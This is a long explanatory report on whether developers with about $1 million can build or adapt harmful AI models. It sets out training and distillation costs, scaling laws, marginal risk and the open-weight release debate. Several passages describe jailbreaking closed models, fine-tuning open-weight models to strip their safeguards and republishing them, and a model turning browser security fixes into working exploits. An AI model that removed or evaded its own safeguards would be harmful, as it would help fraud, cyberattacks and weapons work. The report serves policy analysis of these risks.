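# Can a small, low-funded developer cause serious harm with AI, and what follows for openness and transparency?

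## The question, and why it matters for openness

A small developer is a person or team that builds or adapts AI models with roughly $1 million or less and no large computing cluster of its own. Most university groups, hobbyists and young start-ups fit this description, and so would a fraud ring or terrorist cell that started developing AI. Whether developers this small could cause serious harm affects whether AI companies should let the public download their models, and how much they should publish about how they made them. It also affects whether legislators should give a three-person team the same duties as a company with its own data centres.

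AI companies disagree about openness, and they argued about it publicly in July 2026. An industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), likened downloadable models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign the letter (Willison, 2026). Three days later, it replied that it wanted safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, downloadable or not, and was not asking for a ban on downloadable models as a category. Both sides had in mind models that are very expensive to train. What a person with little money can do, with or without such models, is a separate question.

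### Models, weights and training

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on numbers inside the program called weights, or parameters. Large models have tens of billions of them or more.

Training sets the model's weights. The developer shows the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, is the model's training compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.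 The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A small developer's whole budget would cover less than one per cent of that development cost.

A developer can skip that stage by starting from an existing model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, says that adapting a model this way takes far less money, knowledge and computing power than training a new one, and predicts that the gap will widen.

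Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with outputs from its reasoning model R1. That figure excludes the cost of training V3 in the first place. Many models that look cheap build on an expensive training run that another developer, or the same company, paid for earlier. Distillation requires a teacher, so it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model. But it can spread the teacher's capabilities even when the teacher's weights are secret, because the student is trained only on the outputs.

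A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers send requests and get answers back, and the developer can watch for abuse, block accounts and fix faults. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards, because other people already have copies. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

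### Three questions that people run together

The claim that "anyone" can now make dangerous AI could mean at least three things:

- A small developer can train a dangerous model from nothing.
- A small developer can make a dangerous model out of what others have released.
- A small developer can do harm with a model just as it stands.

A dangerous model need not be a frontier model, so a small team that cannot afford to train a frontier model might still be able to train a dangerous one from scratch. In 2024, NTIA observed that specialised tools for helping biologists design DNA sequences or whole organisms were only beginning to pass 10 billion parameters, and argued that sufficiently capable ones deserve attention at any size. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of more than 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that the size a general model needs for a competitive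 test score had fallen as much as tenfold in a year. Smaller models cost less to run but not always less to make, since some owe their quality to a larger model used to train them.

A developer can make a dangerous model from released parts in two ways. One is to remove a safeguard, such as the trained habit of refusing to explain how to make a poison. The fine-tuning that removes it only exposes whatever the model had already learned about poisons. The other is to add a skill the model lacks, which takes suitable data and probably much more computing power. We can therefore learn little about how hard it is to add skills from evidence that safeguards are easy to remove.

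Using a model as it stands takes no development. A wrongdoer can jailbreak a closed model by wording requests to get past its safeguards, or download a model that someone else has already altered. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks and off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a lab. They attribute the danger from the very largest open-weight models mostly to well-resourced actors, because such models take serious hardware to run and fine-tune. They also warn that one capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and republish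 it for everyone else. These two points are compatible because republishing spares other users the cost of removing the safeguards but not the cost of running the model.

The distinction matters because each route allows for different interventions. If a lab withholds its weights, that does not stop a team that can train its own model. A law that puts duties on developers may not cover a person who only downloads a model.

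### Three grades of harm

"Serious harm" can also be divided into three grades. The lowest is harm to individual victims, such as scams, blackmail, and sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. Bengio and colleagues treat such harms as well documented, though systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. The middle grade is harm that affects many organisations or is very costly, such as a wave of cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general AI models in their operations. The highest grade is mass casualties, and the usual worry is biological weapons. The evidence for this grade is more indirect. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

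The borders are soft. One fraudster with cheap automation might reach so many people that the total loss belongs a grade higher.

A small developer may be able to cause some grades of harm but not others, because the obstacles differ. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno pictures each harmful outcome as a gate with a ladder leading up to it. The actor's existing skills, money, materials and access form part of the ladder, and AI can add rungs. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it is, so a terrible outcome could in principle have a low gate.

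Attackers can conduct entire cyber operations online, and AI can help with most of the steps toward serious harm. Producing a pathogen is harder because it requires physical materials and laboratory work. Building a nuclear weapon is harder still because it requires enriched uranium and specialised facilities, which no model can provide. This ranking reflects the obstacles as of mid-2026, and most of the argument concerns the biological ones.

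### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they already have. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists.

A hardware shop is deciding whether to stock bolt cutters in a town with a bicycle-theft problem. With bolt cutters, a thief can do in ten seconds what takes ten minutes with a hacksaw. That difference is the uplift, which is large for this thief but close to nil for a professional who already owns an angle grinder. If four other shops on the same street sell the same cutters, one more will hardly change the number of stolen bicycles, so the marginal risk of stocking them is tiny, however good the tool is. If no other shop within fifty miles sells them, the marginal risk could be considerable.

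Researchers measure uplift by setting two groups the same task, one with access to a model and the other with only ordinary internet search. The result depends heavily on who is in the groups, and AI companies are often vague about which attackers they are worried about. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026 and found undefined labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced". An exception was the company Magic, whose policy describes an attacker with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Zhang also reviews a scale of attackers from the research institute RAND, which includes a lone professional with a few weeks and at most $10,000. Both budgets are small by the industry's standards, but Magic's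 figure is at least 100 times RAND's.

NTIA set out a test for marginal risk with three comparisons. The risk from an open-weight model has to exceed the risk from a similar closed model, the risk from existing technology such as search engines and less capable AI models, and the risk from weights already in circulation, which nobody can take back. DeepSeek adopted a rule with a similar logic on 3 December 2026 (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). If a new model is weaker in a given risk area than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek may release its weights after the applicable safety tests. If it matches or beats that model, a company committee has to approve the release. If it reaches the level of the closed frontier, DeepSeek also has to show a sufficient margin of safety.

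This kind of comparison can miss risk that builds up in small steps. If each shop compares itself only with the shop next door, each can stock a slightly better cutter than the last and call the added risk negligible, even as the town ends up with far more thefts. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about successive model releases.

The risk is also hard to measure. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what was available before, and evidence of harm may arrive only after a release that nobody can reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning seems slightly too strong, because a few years without catastrophe are some evidence about the safety of the models of those years,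 though little about that of more capable ones.

### What each answer would imply for openness

Open weights are useful, so withholding them does some harm. Researchers need them to study how models work inside. Hospitals can use them while keeping patient data on their own machines, and speakers of minor languages can adapt a model that its maker would never have adapted for them. People without much money benefit greatly, but cheap access to expensive capability is also what makes a release worrying. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restriction is currently the greater danger because of its effects on innovation and liberty.

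If small developers cannot do serious harm, whatever they download, legislators can aim their rules at a few rich labs and leave everyone else alone. Labs can also publish weights, methods and data with little risk from small developers. But states and wealthy criminals can download open weights too, so anyone arguing for or against a release would still have to consider them.

Suppose instead that small developers can do serious harm, but only with what well-funded labs publish. Then there is a case for withholding whatever helps them do it. Model weights are the obvious candidate, but a paper might also help if it contains an algorithmic insight, meaning a method or piece of design knowledge that gets more capability from the same resources. Transparency means disclosing a lab's capabilities, risks, incidents and safety practices, which is different from publishing weights or methods. For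 example, a lab can report that its model failed a safety test without releasing the model.

Withholding weights also works only for a limited time, because open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones after a delay called the capability lag. Withholding may still gain time, which is more useful if defenders take advantage of it. Publishing weights cannot be undone, which is the core of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument against complacency about open weights, as reported in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

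The remaining possibility is that small developers can do serious harm even if others withhold their weights, by training their own models, misusing closed services, or using weights that are already widely available. Withholding weights would then prevent little harm and would deprive defenders of tools. Effort would do more good in defence, through faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders, and stockpiles of vaccines. Nvidia takes a similar position. In a statement that Axios quoted, the company granted that people can misuse open models for cyberattacks, but held that such risks are not unique to open systems. Amodei doubts that defence would be enough in biology. In the Anthropic reply, he worries that capable models could help attackers weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defence against it would take years even in the best case.

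Each of these arguments depends on a condition that evidence can test. In 2024 NTIA judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. More evidence is now available, including measurements of what a given sum buys in training, of the capability lag, and of how novices perform with and without a model. The results may differ with the severity of the harm. If people could commit image abuse regardless of what labs release, but could cause a pandemic only with the help of those releases, a single rule on openness for all models would be wrong for one of the two harms.

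## What a small team can build or adapt

A small developer can get a capable AI model in five ways: train a general model from scratch, fine-tune an open-weight model, distil a stronger model, train a narrow specialised model, or run a finished model with software tools around it. The costs range from a few dollars to far more than $1 million, mostly because some methods build more on work that someone else has already paid for.

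### Training a general model from scratch

A team that trains from scratch needs trillions of words of text, people who can keep a large training run from failing, and a great many hours on specialised chips. The chip-hours are the easiest part to price. Take the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that data centres still rent out widely. At $2 an hour, $1 million rents 500,000 chip-hours. Suppose each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. Then:

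500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 operations per second ≈ 7×10^23 operations

A 2025 US export rule set its threshold for the most powerful models at 10^26 operations (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*). The million dollars buys about 1/140 of that.

An estimate of $2 an hour for renting an H100 GPU is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, when the median advertised price was $3.53.

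| Price of one H100-hour | Chip-hours for $1 million | Operations | Shortfall from 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 (round figure) | 500,000 | 7.2×10^23 | 140 times |
| $2.74 (transactions) | 365,000 | 5.3×10^23 | 190 times |
| $3.53 (advertised) | 283,000 | 4.1×10^23 | 245 times |

Newer chips help somewhat. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which tracks rental prices, lists Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour, and that chip does a little over twice as many operations a second as the H100. At that price, a million dollars buys about 9×10^23 operations, which is still about 110 times too few. A small team also can't count on rental prices falling. The same index shows the H100 dropping from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, but the price had hardly changed by March 2026, and on-demand H100s sold out that February.

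A small developer can rent the chips for a run of this size and does not need its own data centre. At $2.74 per chip per hour, the budget covers 500 chips for a month. In December 2026, Elon Musk said prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising for large, well-connected blocks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. This only partly helps the small team, because 500 chips training one model together need a fast network.

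A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). By that rule, 5.3×10^23 operations would train a model of 7 billion parameters on about 12.6 trillion tokens, producing a respectable small model that is far less capable than frontier models.

Even that assumes the first attempt works. Most of the computing budget at AI labs goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less computing power than the American leaders, also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A team that sets aside half its money for tests can afford a final run only half as large. It avoids some other costs by using published methods, free software and public text collections, so even this route relies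 on other people's spending.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Fine-tuning starts with a model whose general ability the original developer has already paid for. The team trains it further on examples of the behaviour it wants, using a few rented chips. By the six-operations rule, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 novels, takes 12.5 chip-hours. That costs about $35 at $2.74 an hour. Collecting and checking that many tokens of good examples would probably cost far more.

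Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. During training, the chips have to hold each parameter and several numbers used to adjust it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 480 gigabytes, which is the memory of six 80-gigabyte H100s. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The same job then fits on a single H100, though the model can usually learn less.

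The largest open-weight models are much harder to fine-tune. *Kimi K3*, Chinese developer Moonshot AI's description of a model it released in July 2026, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning would need about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 H100s in 70 servers, at roughly $37,000 a day. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, as Tse and colleagues would expect, but a team with a full $1 million could rent the servers for almost four weeks. The skill to run one training job across 70 servers is probably scarcer than the money.

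Adding broad new abilities takes more than a set of examples. Moonshot built the next version of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro, through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a good score. The tasks covered hundreds of fields, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On a leaderboard that scores models on real users' sessions, the model's advantage over the average model rose from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent. So further training can add a good deal, but Moonshot has large resources.

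Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is ordinary and harmless, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues. A hospital or a start-up could therefore end up with a less safe model without intending to.

### Distilling a stronger model

Distillation takes fairly modest computing power, because it relies on two earlier training runs, the teacher's and usually the student's as well.

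The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek used its outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Epoch AI compares the scores:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
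| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion student keeps most of the teacher's ability. It is also much easier to run than the table suggests, because R1 stores 671 billion parameters even though it uses only some of them for each token. The smallest student still does well on MATH but scores less than half as much as R1 on the other two tests, so a single test can overstate how much of its teacher's ability a small distilled model keeps.

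The training itself is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on that much text once takes about 530 H100-hours, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That costs roughly $1,900 at the average H100 price of early 2025, or $1,500 at the October 2026 price.

In 2026 the teacher model's outputs can cost more than the training. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000, which is expensive for a hobbyist but easily affordable for a team with $1 million.

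Distilling from only 1,000 examples, as some researchers have done, costs far less. If each example is 10,000 tokens long and a 32-billion-parameter student model is trained on the set five times, the training takes about seven chip-hours. Renting the chips for that long cost $24 in early 2025 and would cost $18 now. Claims from that period about reasoning models made for less than $50 cover only this last step, not the student's original training, the teacher's training or the researchers' time.

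### What DeepSeek's cost figures leave out

DeepSeek's own figures have the same problem on a larger scale. The company reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, the general model behind R1. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, it reported that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

The first figure is plausible for what it covers. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 operations in all, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above. The same operations would cost $7.6 million at the October 2026 price, although with better methods, a developer would now need fewer for the same result. Epoch AI roughly guesses that OpenAI's o1, the closed model that R1 rivalled, took ten times as many operations, but it still considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

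Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on R1's outputs, and that the $6 million excludes the cost of developing R1. Since DeepSeek also built R1 on top of V3, it is hard to separate the costs of the two models. Casper and colleagues would also count the cost of preparing data and training discarded versions.

Their definition of development costs leaves out salaries and hardware purchases, but a small team can't ignore salaries. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior researcher at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Five such people could use up between half and all of a $1 million budget in a year, not counting the cost of renting chips.

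The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3, but it is the more relevant figure for a small developer because V3's weights are free to download. At the October 2026 price, the same step would cost around $400,000. In principle, a small team could have turned V3 into a model like R1, provided it knew how and its first attempts worked.

Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators not count the cost of open resources that a developer obtains for free, because that cost is often impossible to trace and anyone can already obtain the same capability with no effort. This rule is sensible for deciding what a new project adds, but it is a poor guide to what a capable model costs society to produce. People who quote the low figures often confuse the two.

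### How far distillation lets followers catch up

Most of the evidence on catching up with leading AI developers concerns companies much larger than a small developer. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation probably narrows a gap of this size several-fold but doesn't close it.

How much computing power distillation saves depends heavily on the measure used. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models saved several orders of magnitude when judged by MATH, but only a few-fold when judged by GPQA Diamond. Broader comparisons also suggest a several-fold gain. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Human voters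 preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, though the smaller model does quite a bit worse on some other tests, including ones that need a lot of factual knowledge. These comparisons measure different things (training data for Olmo 3, model size for GPT-5), and Epoch AI calls its own evidence patchy.

Distillation also has limits that more money would not remove. A frontier lab can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. A follower that wants its model to reason across many kinds of task usually has to run large-scale reinforcement learning as well. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, says that distillation helps Chinese labs with benchmark scores but is "not a panacea", and that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

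SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* is more optimistic about followers. It describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out how it did so and close the gap, partly through distillation. The two views are mostly compatible, since followers can catch up with a particular advance after a delay, but the leader may have made another by then.

A small developer can copy a useful part of a stronger model by training on its outputs, but probably cannot afford enough of them to copy all of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, that many output tokens would cost $1 million, a small developer's entire budget.

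### Training a narrow model

A team that needs a model with only one ability can train a much smaller one. Suppose it trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of specialised data, such as chemical formulas, recordings of speech or DNA sequences. This would take about 420 chip-hours by the six-operations rule and cost roughly $1,100. A hundred such runs would use about a tenth of the team's budget.

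That freedom to repeat things is the main advantage of this route. Most of a lab's spending goes on finding out what works, and at this scale a small team can experiment too. A small academic team did something similar with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. According to Epoch AI, the team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about how it worked.

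Small teams are limited by data and expertise. The academics could use protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring and sharing. Where no such collection exists, a team has to produce its own data, and $1 million doesn't pay for much laboratory work. The team also needs someone who knows the field well enough to tell a good prediction from a bad one. This is especially true of specialised biological models, where the choice of data matters a great deal.

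A narrow model can also do only the task it was trained for. One that predicts protein shapes can't explain a laboratory procedure, plan an experiment or write an email to a supplier. A small team can get around this by having a general model use the narrow one as a tool.

A small model need not be narrow in what it can do. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes how Microsoft trained its Phi models on textbook-style material, some of it written by GPT-3.5. On benchmarks, the Phi models matched or beat general models with about twice as many parameters. But they owed part of that success to GPT-3.5, a larger model, so they are an example of distillation as much as of cheap training.

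### Running a finished model with tools around it

The last route involves no training. The team takes a finished model and writes, or downloads, a program that passes it a task, carries out the commands it produces, and feeds the results back until the task is done. The program might let the model search the web, run code or control a browser. Engineers call the program a harness or scaffold, and they call the model and program together an agent.

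Tools can greatly improve a model's performance. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 51.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when it works alone, and 70 per cent with tools. The harness does not have to be elaborate or expensive. In Moonshot AI's tests on a set of programming tasks, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with the company's own harness and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that is free to download. On that test at least, a small team using the free harness would have done almost as well.

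A small team using an existing open-weight model pays for each task instead of for training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. At that price, $1 million would pay for about a thousand attempts.

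Whether the team can run the model on its own computer depends mainly on memory:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Quantization, which rounds the parameters more coarsely, can cut this to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. This shrinks a 30-billion-parameter model from 60 gigabytes to 15. It then fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, which has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, with room left for the text the model is processing. Such a model is well behind the frontier, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer cards matched frontier performance within a year of its being reached.

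Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would fill the memory of 44 of the larger gaming cards. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, because its designers divided most of the network into hundreds of parts, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. This reduces computation but saves very little memory, since the next token may need different experts.

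A professional server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so it takes two to hold a model of this size. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), the instructions for a widely used program that runs models, lists two such servers as a tested setup for Kimi K3, which is the same size. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes getting it to work on the same hardware. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* rounds the experts to 2.5 bits per parameter, which shrinks the model to roughly 0.9 terabytes, small enough to fit on one server.

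Renting servers like these would not be a large expense for a small developer, though buying them would be. At the H100's price, which is usually lower than the H200's, renting sixteen chips costs about $44 an hour, or roughly $1,000 a day and $384,000 for a year without interruption.

For most small users, it is cheaper still to pay a company that already runs the model. At $10 per million output tokens, $44 buys 4.4 million tokens. A team would have to generate more than that every hour, or over 1,200 tokens a second around the clock, before renting its own servers became cheaper (ignoring the smaller charge for input). A host can charge less because it shares its chips among many customers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by a company that tracks chip prices, estimates that an H100 running one mid-sized open-weight model produces a million tokens for $0.27 when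 fully busy and $0.64 under a more ordinary load.

So a person with a laptop can use a model that is too large to run on it. The host can block a wrongdoer's account, but if the model is open-weight, the wrongdoer can switch to another host. In September 2026, Ornn counted 18 to 22 hosts for each of several popular open-weight models, and the most expensive host charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. A user refused by every host could still rent the two servers and run a private copy.

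## How capability depends on computing power

A $1 million training run uses about 190 times less computing power than one at the US export rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The cheaper run produces a worse model, but not one that is 190 times worse. How much worse it is matters most for a small developer who wants to train a dangerous model from scratch.

### The scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss for a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50 per cent and 2.3 if p was 10 per cent. Researchers average these losses over a large body of text.

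The average falls with training compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C operations, assuming the developer has enough data and divides the operations sensibly between a larger model and more text.
- E is the irreducible loss. No amount of computing power removes it, because nobody can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next.
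- A is a constant that sets the size of the avoidable part of the loss.
- α sets how quickly the avoidable part shrinks as C grows.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) takes E = 1.7, A = 1,070 and α = 0.155 from earlier studies. With these values, ten times as much computing power cuts the avoidable loss by 30 per cent, and halving it takes nearly 90 times as much. The exponent, α, is uncertain. An influential estimate from 2020 put it at 0.057, which would make the returns much lower still.

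### What a smaller budget costs

Suppose a small developer trains with C operations and a large one with k times as many. The gap between their losses is:

L(C) − L(kC) = [E + A·C^(−α)] − [E + A·(kC)^(−α)] = A·C^(−α)·(1 − k^(−α))

The irreducible loss cancels out. The last factor depends only on k, so it stays the same as long as the large developer keeps the same multiple of the small one's computing power. But C^(−α) gets closer to zero as C grows, and the gap shrinks with it. For k = 190 the numbers are:

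| Small developer's operations | Large developer's operations | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3×10^21 | 10^24 | 2.16 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| 5.3×10^23 | 10^26 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| 5.3×10^25 | 10^28 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

The middle row compares a training run that costs $1 million now with one at the export rule's threshold. A loss of 1.92 means the $1 million model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14.6 per cent. The large developer's model gives it 16.5 per cent, and a perfect predictor would give it 18.3 per cent. This looks like a small improvement for 190 times the computing power.

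But the ratio of the small developer's avoidable loss to the large developer's stays at k^α, or about 2.25, in every row. Much of the disagreement about whether small developers can catch up is about whether useful ability depends on the difference between these losses or on their ratio.

### Cheaper training helps rich and poor alike

A better training method has the same effect in the formula as more operations, so the rows of the table can also stand for successive years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this with two functions:

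performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better.

When either function improves, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Every budget, including the largest, also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

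The paper illustrates this result with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large investor is the first to reach a new capability X. After further improvements, the company reaches it too, followed later by the individual. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond X.

If X is dangerous, a well-funded lab therefore probably develops it first, and has some time before small developers can train a model with the same capability. The lab can use that time to test the model, warn others and build defences. But it has to notice the danger, and Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a capability may be discovered only after the model is widely available. Defences may also not be ready in time, particularly in biotechnology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one.

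This order can break if the lab releases the model's weights, which gives everyone the capability at once, or if thieves steal them. The capability may also come from a narrow model that was never expensive. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3, a language model from the same period, needed. That many operations cost about $190 at the October 2026 price, so a small team with the right data could in principle be the first to develop such a capability.

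Small developers can catch up completely when performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and richer developers have had almost no accuracy left to gain since then.

### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of progress in training methods. It fits a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which each parameter and token of data counts for more the later the model appeared. By this estimate, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

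Ten halvings reduce the computing power required by a factor of 1,024. At eight months per halving, better methods alone would take six years and eight months to achieve this. The confidence interval gives a range of about four years to nearly 12.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects other estimates. Some cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while others cover all of training.

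| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Time to halve | Time for a thousandfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, small scale | 1.5 times | 21 months | 17 years |
| Pre-training, frontier scale | 2.5 times | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Pre-training, eight-month halving | 2.8 times | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 7 months | 5.5 years |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 4 months | 3 years |

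The range is very wide, partly because developers have published so little about the computing power behind models since 2024.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a lab's lead lasts against people who train their own models. A developer with k times less computing power has to wait for the computing power needed to halve log2(k) times. For k = 190, that is 7.6 halvings, which take about five years at eight months each. If a model trained with 10^26 operations today had a dangerous capability, a developer with $1 million could train something similar in about 2031, given the data and the skill. The wait would be 13 years at the small-scale rate and just over two at the highest rate. Cheaper chips would shorten it, but the rental price of an H100 has hardly moved since mid-2025.

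### GPT-2, then and now

The language model GPT-2 is a useful check on these rates, because its developer, OpenAI, once considered it too risky to release. In February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model over concerns about malicious applications. It released a version 8 per cent of the size instead, according to MIT Technology Review. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions while selected research institutions studied the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the stages left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the full model that November.

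Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a model that took three hours and about $73 to train on eight rented H100s. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

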